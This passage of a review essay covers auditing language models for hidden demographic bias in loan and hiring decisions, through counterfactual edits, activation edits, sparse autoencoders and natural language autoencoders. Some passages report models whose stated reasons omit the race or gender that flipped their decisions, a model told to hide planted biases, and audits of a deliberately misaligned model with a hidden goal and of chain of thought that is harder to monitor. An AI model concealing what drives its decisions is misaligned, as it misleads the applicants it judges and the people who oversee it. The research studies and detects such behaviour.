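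The search's results are also less favourable to reasoning models than Chua and Evans's. QwQ-32B is a reasoning model, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is an ordinary one built on the same base. On loan decisions, the search dropped 97.0% of QwQ's significant factors because the model cited them, and 97.2% of the ordinary model's. Each model had three unverbalized biases left.

### Edits that change too much

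The test assumes that two versions of an application differ only in the factor under study. Edits by a language model often break this assumption. The editing model replaced a community college with Harvard to vary the prestige of the school, but it also replaced a two-year degree with a bachelor's degree. It removed achievements to shorten a CV. The quality check dropped 42% of all proposed factors and 65% of those for hiring. A human judge rated 75 pairs on the same five-point scale, and 80% of these ratings were within one point of the model's.

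Some imperfect edits passed the checks. In the published example of formal writing, the casual applicant wants a loan to "just relax and have some great times" on holiday, while the formal applicant wants his family to recharge and create lasting memories. The formal version also adds a family, so either the style or the family could explain why Gemma rejected the first applicant and approved the second.

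An accurate edit can also have more than one meaning. To find out why models preferred CVs that listed Spanish, Arcuschin and colleagues added other languages to CVs and tested four further models on 200 pairs each. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while French and German had effects between −2.5 and 2.0 points. This suggests that the models responded more to an association with ethnicity than to language skills in general, but the evidence is weak because none of these effects passed the full series of tests.

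### Small effects

The 52 effects ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 points, with an average of 3.4. An effect of this size changes the outcome for about 34 in every 1,000 applicants, which matters if a lender uses the model for all its decisions, but it is difficult to measure. The paired tests were significant, but 17 of the 52 published confidence intervals include zero, probably because the researchers calculated them with a formula for two separate samples, which ignores the pairing. Their interval for the religion effect is 0.4 to 7.0 points, while a paired calculation from the counts above gives 2.2 to 5.2.

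Arcuschin and colleagues use strict tests that suppress borderline findings, so their list of biases is probably incomplete. They call their effect sizes lower bounds for the same reason, but strict tests also favour effects that happened to look large in the sample, so the reported sizes may be too high. When the researchers generated new edits three times for Gemma 3 12B in hiring, one female-gender edit raised acceptance by 2.0, 2.0 and 0.2 points. In five complete runs of the search on loans, a gender effect appeared every time and a minority-ethnicity effect only twice, though the direction never reversed.

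To test the search on planted biases, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to always approve or reject loans because of a certain factor. They told the model to hide 40 of these biases and to state another 40 openly. The search found 34 of the 40 hidden biases and correctly left out all 40 stated ones. However, a rule that decides every case is much easier to detect than a shift of three points.

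### Newer models and other kinds of application

Small preferences in the same direction persist in some models from 2026. In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had 18 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, rate fictional applicants for loans, jobs and rented homes from 0 to 100. The applicants' circumstances were the same within each setting, and the prompt stated their race and gender. On average, women scored 0.4 to 0.7 points higher than men, and Black applicants 0.9 to 1.6 points higher than white applicants. There were exceptions; for example, Claude Sonnet 5 rated Black applicants lower for loans. Chupilkin asked only for a score, so the results don't show whether the models would have mentioned race or gender in their reasons.

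*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) tested models that rank CVs and found that changing demographic details altered the shortlists about as much as running the same model again. For GPT-6.1 Sol, changing the details altered them less than a rerun did. An auditor therefore also needs to run the unchanged application several times to learn how often the decision changes by chance.

The direction can also reverse when the sensitive information is less explicit. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, gave four small, older models two versions of 8,373 real mortgage applications. One version placed the home in a neighbourhood with a high share of Black, Hispanic or Asian residents, and the other in a mostly white neighbourhood of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. Three of the models refused the first version significantly more often. The largest gap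 was in New York, where Llama 3.1 refused 54.7% of applicants when the home was in a Hispanic neighbourhood and 34.0% of the same applicants when it was in a white one. Telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood's demographics did not reliably reduce the gaps.

For each refusal, the models also had to choose reasons from nine standard codes, such as credit history or insufficient cash. When a model refused both versions, it usually gave more reasons for the one in the minority neighbourhood, although the applicant's finances were identical. This was true even of Mistral-7B, which refused the two versions almost equally often. Lenders' reason codes tell applicants what to fix before they apply again, so a model can treat applicants unequally through its reasons even when its decisions are the same.

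## Explanations read from a model's internal activity

A model's written reasons can leave out an applicant's race or gender even when changing it reverses the decision. The information still has to pass through the model to affect the decision, so researchers have looked for it inside the model. At each layer, a language model represents each token as an activation, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Nobody can read these numbers directly, but researchers can search them for a concept they already have in mind, or train other networks to translate them into something readable.

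Finding a concept in a model's activations does not show that the model uses it. Brandl and colleagues could recover gender from most of an ordinary classifier's representations of biographies, even though the classifier performed almost equally well for men and women. A better test is to remove the concept and run the model again. If a gap between groups closes, it depended on what the researcher removed. A gap that remains is harder to interpret, because the model may store the concept in a form that the removal missed.

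### Race and gender as directions

The simplest way to locate a concept is to compare average activations. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, ran language models on invented scenarios, such as hiring and credit decisions, that differed in the person's race or gender. For race, they subtracted the average activation for one group from the average for the other. They divided each entry of the result by its standard deviation, so that highly variable entries would not dominate, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction u. The position of an activation v along it is the dot product v · u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. They did the same for gender and then edited every activation:

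v′ = v − (v · u_race − b_race) u_race − (v · u_gender − b_gender) u_gender

Suppose each activation has two numbers, with equal standard deviations, and the activations average (6, 8) for white people and (3, 4) for Black people. The difference is (3, 4), so u is (0.6, 0.8). The averages lie at 10 and 5 along this direction, and the midpoint is 7.5. An activation of (7, 6) lies at 9, so the edit subtracts 1.5 times u and gives (6.1, 4.8), which is at 7.5. The edit moves every other activation to 7.5 too, so the model can no longer use this direction to distinguish the groups.

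A cruder edit sets the position to zero. In the example, this would turn (7, 6) into (1.6, −1.2), whose position of 0 is far from the 5 to 10 typical of the two groups. In early tests, zeroing worked for two of the models, but Gemma 3 could no longer give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks therefore used the midpoint, and applied the edit to every token in every layer.

### Hiring gaps that appear with realistic details

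The hiring test used 111 real CVs for IT jobs, with names and pronouns changed to signal race and gender. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate, in one of four wordings. In a simple version of the task, four open models recommended Black and white candidates for interview at rates that differed by about 2 percentage points or less.

Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its locations and the description of its culture from its careers page. In some prompts, they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. The racial gap of one model, Mistral Small, rose from 2 to 11 points.

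It was hard to predict which details would matter. With Meta's company description, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models gave brief reasons first, but returned when the prompt also asked for the top 10%. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude Sonnet 4 in that test because the newer model rejected almost everyone.) Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's description left gaps of similar size.

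The written reasons did not reveal the gaps. Karvonen and Marks searched them for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found no mention of race or gender. They then examined Claude Sonnet 4 with its longer reasoning switched on, in a setting where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. For 63 CVs, its decision changed when the name and pronouns changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. In one pair, it accepted Tamika Williams on the grounds that her government IT skills would transfer to a technology company. It rejected Todd Baker, who had the same CV, partly on the grounds that he lacked experience at a modern technology company. Some of the 63 decisions may have flipped by chance, but a model that usually reported the influence of race or gender would have mentioned it at least a few times.

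Editing the race and gender directions reduced the gaps in the open models to under 2.5 points in all cases and under 1 point in most. The directions came from invented scenarios, and the test used real CVs and different prompts, so the edit did not depend on the wording of the text it came from. The edit requires access to the model's activations, which outside auditors of GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini don't have.

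### A college as a proxy for race

Karvonen and Marks also added one line to anonymised CVs, saying that the candidate was an active member of a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly white (Georgetown or Emory). They paired colleges that were in the same city and had broadly similar academic standing. The open models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges.

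A swap test or word attributions alone could show that "Howard" affected the models' responses, but not which of its associations did. Besides their associations with race, Howard and Georgetown differ in prestige and in the subjects they are known for, and an employer might defend a preference based on those differences. But the edit greatly reduced the gap, even though the directions came from scenarios that signalled race in other ways. This suggests that the models were responding to the college largely as a sign of race.

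The argument depends on the edit changing little except race and gender, and the evidence for this is mixed. The table shows scores on MMLU (a multiple-choice test of general knowledge) and the share of candidates recommended for interview under realistic conditions.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
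| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the correction of bias, but this cannot fully explain the change in Gemma 3 12B. If white candidates were raised to the rate of Black candidates, closing a 12-point racial gap, the average rate would rise by 6 points. Closing an equally large gender gap in the same way would add another 6. The rate rose by 13.5 points, so the edit probably also made the model more lenient for reasons unrelated to race or gender. In the simple version of the task, no model's interview rate changed by more than 1.8 points.

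### Sparse autoencoder features

To compute a direction, researchers have to decide in advance which concept to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead learns thousands of directions without any labels, and people then work out what each one represents. It rewrites an activation x as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error

Each v is a feature's direction, each f is how active that feature is on this text, and b is a constant. Training minimises the error plus a penalty on the size of the f values. The penalty leaves most f values at zero, which shortens the list of active features but reduces accuracy. A biography might activate one feature for female pronouns and another for hospitals. Setting the pronoun feature to zero subtracts its part of the activation and leaves the rest unchanged.

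Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used such features to repair a biased classifier. They trained autoencoders on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The autoencoders had 64 times as many features as an activation has numbers. The error terms, which are the parts of the activations that the features missed, accounted for 1% to 15% of the variation. The researchers kept these terms in the computation, so the model still used them.

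### Removing gender features with SHIFT

The repair method, called SHIFT, addresses a case in which the training data cannot reveal the bias. Marks and colleagues took biographies from Bias in Bios but kept only male professors and female nurses. A classifier trained on this set can reach perfect accuracy by learning the occupation or by learning the gender, and no labelled example shows which one is right. They trained a linear classifier on Pythia's activations and then followed four steps:

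1. Find the features that affect the classifier's accuracy on the training biographies. The effect of a feature is the change in the classifier's loss when the feature is set to zero. Marks and colleagues estimated this for all features with a version of integrated gradients, and 67 features had a large enough effect.
2. Read each feature. They looked at the passages of ordinary web and book text that activated it most strongly, and at the words whose probability changed most when they removed it. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to the occupation, including features that promote female-associated language in biographies of women.
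3. Set the 55 features to zero whenever the classifier runs.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased biographies with those features still removed.

They tested the result on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The gender column below shows how often the output matched the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female. A classifier that ignores gender would score about 50% in that column. The last column gives the accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy of the four.

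| Classifier | Occupation correct | Output matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

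The ordinary classifier relied mostly on gender. Because the four groups are the same size, its overall figures imply an accuracy of about 99% on male professors and female nurses, but only 25% on female professors and male nurses. After SHIFT, these accuracies were about 93% and 85%.

People's judgments of the features were about as useful as labelled data. For the fourth row of the table, the researchers used the balanced set to choose the 55 features that contributed most to matching gender, then removed them. Accuracy on occupations was the same as when they removed the features that people had judged irrelevant, but accuracy for the worst group was lower.

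Gender still predicted every label in the retrained classifier's training data, so the classifier could have relearned the shortcut from any usable sign of gender that was left. Its output matched gender only 52.0% of the time, so the readers had removed nearly everything it could have used. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted names and pronouns but did not achieve this.

SHIFT's success depended on reading the whole list of 67 features. A much shorter list would have revealed the problem, because five features picked at random would almost always include at least one of the 55 irrelevant ones. But a reader who saw only five features and removed them would have left at least 50 of the irrelevant ones in place.

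Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a way to remove unwanted signals without knowing them in advance, but their experiment only partly tests this. They built a training set in which gender was the shortcut and then interpreted the features on their own, so they knew what to look for. An auditor who did not suspect gender might still have noticed dozens of features related to it, but a subtler bias might involve only one or two features with ambiguous meanings.

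### The same task on larger models

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, repeated the task on Pythia-70M and on two larger models, Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Their method, CircuitLasso, selects the features in a different way. It predicts the label from the autoencoder features at a single layer and looks for the coefficients A that minimise

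prediction loss + λ × sum of the absolute values of A

The second term pushes most coefficients to zero, and a larger λ leaves fewer features. People then read the features with the largest coefficients and remove those related to gender. The method needs no gradients from the language model. A large coefficient shows only that a feature predicts the label, so removing the feature tests whether the classifier relies on it.

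The table gives the accuracy on occupations, with the accuracy for the worst group in brackets.

| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 61.9% (24.4%) | 69.6% (4.1%) | 70.8% (23.4%) |
| SHIFT | 88.5% (76.0%) | 72.8% (43.7%) | 77.1% (67.9%) |
| CircuitLasso | 90.5% (75.8%) | 77.5% (50.5%) | 81.5% (69.8%) |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% (89.0%) | 94.2% (92.4%) | 96.0% (90.3%) |
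| CircuitLasso with retraining | 94.2% (88.7%) | 95.1% (92.9%) | 96.9% (91.5%) |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% (91.4%) | 95.1% (91.7%) | 95.7% (90.5%) |

CircuitLasso was slightly more accurate than SHIFT at predicting occupations and seven to eight times faster. On the 9-billion-parameter model, it took 107 seconds, while SHIFT took 908. These times leave out the human reading, which may take longer than the computation. CircuitLasso selected 41 to 59 features, depending on the model, and SHIFT selected 49 to 71.

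Retraining mattered much more for the larger models. SHIFT without retraining raised accuracy by more than 26 points on Pythia, but by only 3 points on the smaller Gemma model and 6 on the larger one. Removing the features took away most of the classifier's access to gender, but its remaining weights were poorly suited to telling professors from nurses. An auditor who judged the features only by accuracy after removal could therefore wrongly conclude that they mattered little.

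Simpler methods also came close on the larger models. A classifier that used only a few features reached 90.5% on the smaller Gemma model and 95.0% on the larger one. Yin and colleagues present the experiment as a demonstration that their method is useful and do not claim that it is inherently more accurate. In a separate test on 17 small networks whose internal connections were known, CircuitLasso made about as many errors as the best existing method, and 81% of its errors were missed connections. The penalty that keeps an explanation short makes this kind of error more likely.

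Karvonen and Marks tried to use autoencoder features as an early warning. In models that seemed fair in the simple hiring test, they looked for race- or gender-related features among those that most influenced the yes-or-no decision. Models with more of these features tended to have larger gaps under realistic conditions. However, they had few models to compare and many ways of running the analysis, and attempts to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail gave inconsistent results.

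### Descriptions of activations in ordinary language

Reading autoencoder features takes time, because someone has to study many example texts to work out what each feature means. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, had language models at Anthropic write the explanation instead. A natural language autoencoder consists of two models that start as copies of the one under study. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes a description of it in fewer than 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards both for a small difference between the original activation h and the reconstruction:

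error = average of ‖h − reconstruction‖²

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of this error to the error from always guessing the average activation. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than guessing the average.

This objective rewards accuracy but not readability. In early experiments, some verbalizers became more accurate by writing garbled text that the reconstructor could still use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained the verbalizer on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and added a penalty that helps keep its output readable. After the initial training, the descriptions explained 30–40% of the variance. Further training raised this to 60–80%, but the writing steadily got worse.

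They also tested how much accuracy depended on the exact wording. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced accuracy only slightly, so most of the information was in the meaning of the text, not in a hidden code. Shortening the descriptions to two or three sentences reduced accuracy substantially.

A description can score high on this measure without mentioning gender. If gender accounts for 1% of the variance in a model's activations, leaving it out lowers the fraction of variance explained by only about 0.01, but a signal this small could still decide a close case between two applicants.

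The descriptions sometimes include personal traits that the model could infer from the text, such as the user's gender or occupation. In one investigation, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered some English messages in Russian or another language. According to the descriptions, the model had represented the user as a native speaker of that language well before it replied, based on weak or irrelevant cues. In one case, it still answered in Russian after the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne" in the message. They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and later found such examples.

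A description that mentions a user's gender would show that the information is present, but not that it affects the decision. To test whether it does, a researcher can edit the description, use the reconstructor to produce an activation from each version, and add the scaled difference to the model's original activation. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching edits to related words in the description of a half-finished poem, the model often ended the next line with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit". The edit succeeded only about half the time. An auditor could likewise change "female" to "male" in the description of a job application and see whether the decision changes, although making the swap directly in the application would take less work and be more reliable.

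The published audits that use this method concern safety, such as whether a model has a hidden goal or suspects that it is being tested. Neither Fraser-Taliente and colleagues nor Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, describes an audit of unequal treatment between groups. In a test with a deliberately misaligned model, an automated auditor without access to the training data found the hidden motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts when it used the descriptions, and in less than 3% when it used other tools.

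### False statements in the descriptions

The descriptions often contain false statements, and further training did not make these less common. Anthropic cites a description that quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, a description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about details. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were more often true than those that appeared once. Deleting a true claim tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

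An auditor can check a claim about the text by reading it, but a claim such as "the model regards this applicant as less committed because she is a mother" is much harder to check. The verbalizer is a language model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that it could make inferences that go beyond the activation. It might describe a nurse as a woman because of its own associations, even if the activation contained nothing about gender. An auditor could try to detect this by having the verbalizer describe activations from the same CV with different names and checking whether its claims change with the name.

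The computation required also makes it hard to test many applications. Describing every token of a 1,000-token CV would take about 500,000 tokens of output. Training takes a lot of computation too. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the main stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

### Full and partial explanations

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain completely how its models work by breaking them into readable parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team now prioritises work that can improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. Lindsey writes that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability to understand misaligned behaviour and catch it during training and use. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for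 Interpretability* (2025).

Lindsey thinks it is becoming more urgent to improve, test and use methods that inspect activations directly, partly because newer models can do more of their work without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this trend continues, written reasons may become even less useful for finding biases like those in the hiring tests.

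A partial explanation can be enough to test a suspected bias. Karvonen and Marks showed that Mistral Small's racial gap depended on the directions they edited, without having to understand how the model evaluates a CV. But a partial explanation cannot rule out biases that nobody has suspected, because they may lie in activity it leaves out.

Some researchers think fuller explanations are closer than this change of priorities suggests. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that most individual neurons are understandable even in models with trillions of parameters, and that earlier evidence to the contrary came largely from fixable problems with the networks and tools. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will be active.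 In 2024, however, Marks and colleagues abandoned a neuron-based version of SHIFT because they could interpret almost none of the neurons. Repeating that experiment on a current model would show whether neuron descriptions are now good enough to find and remove a gender shortcut without a separate autoencoder.

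## Measurements of how much accuracy a simpler explanation loses

Rao's theorems show that an explanation much simpler than the model must get something wrong, but they don't show how much accuracy is lost when a list of five words is used to explain a real classifier. Researchers measure this by varying the length of an explanation and comparing each version with the model. The results depend heavily on how they define lost accuracy, and an explanation can score well on a common measure while leaving out a bias in the model.

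### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the two faithfulness measures in Wang and colleagues' study, date from 2020, when DeYoung and colleagues introduced them as part of a benchmark called ERASER. Let f be the probability that the model gives its original prediction, and let T be the top-ranked words in the text x:

sufficiency = f(x) − f(only the words in T)

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the words in T)

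A good explanation has low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness.

In the two-word toxicity model, the comment with both "gay" and "stupid" scores 0.70, and the measures are:

| Words shown | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65 | 0 |
| "stupid" | 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10 | 0.70 − 0.35 = 0.35 |
| "stupid" and "gay" | 0 | 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65 |

Showing "stupid" removes most of the shortfall, but the remaining 0.10 still decides whether the comment exceeds the website's removal threshold of 0.65.

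Showing more words usually lowers sufficiency and raises comprehensiveness. Researchers often report only the average over several lengths, as *Gender Bias in Explainability* describes, and the average hides how quickly the loss shrinks. Here, averaging over one and two words gives 0.05 for sufficiency and 0.50 for comprehensiveness. A model that writes free text has no fixed set of labels, so f is often the log-probability of one particular response. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applied both measures to six language models but used only seven prompts, too few to establish how the loss generally changes with the number of words.

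An explanation can get a better sufficiency score because it hides a bias. In the earlier example of a woman's biography, her score for "surgeon" starts at 0.60, five medical terms add 0.25, and 40 other words subtract 0.40. The full biography scores 0.45, but the medical terms alone score 0.85, so an explanation that lists only those terms has a sufficiency of 0.45 − 0.85 = −0.40. Lower values are usually treated as better, and *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) also follows this rule. The explanation therefore gets an excellent result although it omits the 40 words that lowered her score. An auditor should instead look at how far the value is from zero.

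### Texts with most of their words missing

The main objection to both measures, as with occlusion, is that deleting words creates texts unlike those the model was trained on. If an explanation keeps 5% of a 40-word comment, the model has to score a text of two words and 38 blanks. Suppose it gives such texts a score of about 0.65, whichever two words remain. Every two-word explanation of a comment that scored 0.70 then has a sufficiency of about 0.05, even if the words were chosen at random.

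This may be why the number of words shown hardly affected sufficiency in El Kacemi and colleagues' study of court cases. Testing equally long lists of random words would show how much of a good score depends on which words are chosen.

A softer version of the measures erases part of each token's embedding instead of deleting whole words. *Gender Bias in Explainability* explains that the tester randomly sets some of the numbers in the embedding to zero. A token with an importance of 0.8 keeps about 80% of its numbers in the sufficiency test and about 20% in the comprehensiveness test. The resulting inputs are closer to ordinary text than inputs with whole words deleted, but they still differ from it because a partly erased embedding does not belong to any real word.

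Another option is to vary the omitted features instead of blanking them. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, define effective complexity as the smallest number of top-ranked features that keeps the expected error below a chosen tolerance while the other features vary. It is a practical counterpart of Rao's explanation complexity that counts features instead of bits. In the two-word model, suppose "gay" is present half the time. If an explanation fixes only "stupid", the expected squared error is half of 0.10², or 0.005. The effective complexity is then one word at a tolerance of 0.01 and two words at 0.001, so whether the explanation includes "gay" depends on the tolerance.

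### Sparse autoencoders with more or fewer active features

For explanations of a model's internal activity, simplicity is often the number of autoencoder features active on each token. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the error of publicly released autoencoders. These are their results for one layer of Gemma 2 9B:

| Features in total | Active features | Variance unexplained | Unexplained outside the main direction |
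|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 35 | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| 16,384 | 127 | 18.1% | 28.2% |
| 131,072 | 58 | 17.5% | 27.2% |
| 131,072 | 110 | 14.6% | 22.7% |

In the smaller autoencoder, using 3.6 times as many active features reduced the unexplained variance by only about a quarter. The larger autoencoder did slightly better with 58 active features than the smaller one did with 127. The larger one therefore lists fewer active features for each token, but people have to interpret eight times as many features overall.

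The last column matters because a few extremely large values can dominate a model's activations. Most of the variance then lies along a single direction, and an autoencoder that reproduces this direction gets a high score even if it reproduces the rest badly. In Qwen 2.5 7B, Delisle and Tan's autoencoders explained 99.96% of the variance. But only about 0.11% of the variance lay outside the main direction, and the autoencoders missed a third of it, which could include information about a person's gender.

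The total error also doesn't show which information is missing. Suppose an activation consists of one number for occupation and one for gender, both equal to 1. One autoencoder reconstructs it as (1, 0.5) and another as (0.5, 1). Both have a squared error of 0.25, and each needs only one active feature, but the first loses half of the gender signal and the second loses half of the occupation signal. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that autoencoders with equal error and equal sparsity can differ in this way.

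A second way to measure the loss is to put the reconstruction back into the model and see how well it still predicts text. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, use the score

loss recovered = (loss with reconstruction − loss with zeros) / (original loss − loss with zeros)

The score can be close to 1 even when the reconstruction raises the loss by 10%. For example, the score is 0.98 if the original loss is 2.0, the reconstruction raises it to 2.2, and setting the activation to zero raises it to 12.

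In one study, researchers trained more than 200 autoencoders with 20 to 1,000 active features. More active features gave more faithful reconstructions, while fewer often made the features easier to interpret. The researchers suggest 50 to 150 active features as a reasonable compromise. Variance explained and text prediction can also respond differently to the number of active features. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), doubling that number from 80 to 160 hardly changed the variance explained, but the models generally predicted text better.

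Neither measure shows whether people could use the features to remove a bias. *SAEBench* includes a version of the SHIFT test that removes a few features linked to an unwanted signal, such as gender, and checks whether a classifier improves at its intended task. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used this test on 13 autoencoders trained on different amounts and selections of data. Their loss recovered ranged from 0.923 to 0.965, with 271 to 405 active features. The autoencoder with the lowest loss recovered had the best result on the bias test. For nine of the 13, removing 20 features made the classifier worse.

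Allowing an autoencoder too few active features can also make those features misleading. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained an autoencoder on an artificial model with known features, and allowed it fewer active features than the model used. The autoencoder blended correlated features, because this reconstructed the activations better than the true features could under the same limit. In biographies where most nurses are women, a feature labeled "nurse" could therefore also partly represent gender.

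### Choosing which internal features to show

A short explanation shows only the highest-ranking features, and these can depend on chance. Delisle and Tan found that, on average, 47 of the 50 most important features in a GPT-2 autoencoder had no match in one trained with a different random seed. Of 50 features picked at random from the whole autoencoder, about 27 would have had no match. The autoencoders had used different combinations of features to rebuild the same main direction. Removing that direction before training largely solved the problem, as did penalizing the size of feature activations. Marks and colleagues used such a penalty in the autoencoders for SHIFT, so their results are probably less affected.

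In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared rankings of 116 features in GPT-2 with the effects of changing each feature. The best correlation between attributed importance and actual effect was only 0.28. When they inserted emotional language into a neutral sentence, the attributions distinguished the affected features from others fairly well, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, but the score was only 0.52 when they deleted the emotional word. An explanation based on such attributions could miss a bias that depends on what a CV leaves out.

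### A circuit small enough to label

A circuit is a more ambitious explanation that shows how features in different layers affect one another. Marks and colleagues built circuits for how Pythia-70M chooses between singular and plural verbs. To measure a circuit's faithfulness, they set everything outside it to its average value and calculated:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(full model) − m(empty circuit))

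The circuit for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like does" was limited to 86 nodes so that people could label them all. Its faithfulness was 0.21, meaning it reproduced about a fifth of the model's performance, measured by the model's preference for the correct verb form.

Some small circuits are more faithful. In circuits built with autoencoders, fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance on average across four types of sentence, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 individual neurons. But some of those nodes were the autoencoders' error terms, which nobody can interpret.

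Deleting a few nodes from the full model eliminated its performance on the task. A circuit can therefore contain some parts that the model needs for the task and still omit most of the other parts it needs. The 86-node circuit suggested a plausible account of how the model finds the subject and retains its number across the clause, but the account explains only part of the behaviour.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar data

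A simplification that matches the model on ordinary data may fail on unusual data. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers to close brackets in sequences with 20 types of bracket. To choose the right closing bracket, a model uses an attention head to find the matching opening bracket. The researchers reduced the numbers that this head uses for matching to their four strongest directions. On new sequences with familiar patterns of opening and closing, the simplified and original models made the same prediction nearly 100% of the time. On unfamiliar patterns, the original model remained almost perfect, but the simplified model often gave different answers.

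A similar gap appeared in models trained to predict the next character of Java code. After simplification of one attention head that helps copy names from earlier in a program, the model agreed with the original 75% of the time on repeated names in Java, but only 61% of the time in programming languages it had not seen. The gap was smaller for predictions that depend mostly on nearby characters.

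Simplifying a model can also make it seem more accurate than it is. In another experiment, Friedman and colleagues made the attention head attend only to its highest-scoring position. On sequences with more deeply nested brackets than in training, the simplified model was slightly more accurate than the original. An auditor who tested the simplified model would have underestimated how often the original fails.

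A simpler explanation may lose accuracy because simplification keeps whatever varies most across the data, while a model can rely on information that varies little. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. Keeping only the two strongest directions was enough for the network to identify the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until at least four were kept.

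This is a reason to worry about rare groups, although neither study tested any. If only 1% of comments are in a minority dialect, a simplified model could disagree with the original on most of them and still match it on more than 99% of all comments. An auditor who used the simplified model could miss a bias against the dialect's speakers or report one that doesn't exist. Fitting the simplification on more comments in the dialect might help, but Friedman and colleagues warn that a weakly represented feature can be lost even when the data include it.

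### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that important decisions should not depend on models that need a separate explanation, because such an explanation is sometimes wrong about the model. If it matched the model perfectly, it could replace the model. She also disputed that readable models must be less accurate, especially for data with meaningful features, such as a person's age and number of previous convictions.

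One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica journalists fitted a simpler model to its scores and found that race was a factor in the simpler model. Rudin pointed out that COMPAS itself might not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history, which anyone could check if the model were readable.

The simplest readable model for text is a linear bag-of-words model, which ignores word order and adds up a weight for each word present. Simple linear models can be almost as accurate as a neural network on some tasks. If the hospital in Wood-Doughty and colleagues' study used the linear imitation instead of the network, predictive accuracy would be only 0.005 lower, and the linear model's weights would explain its predictions exactly.

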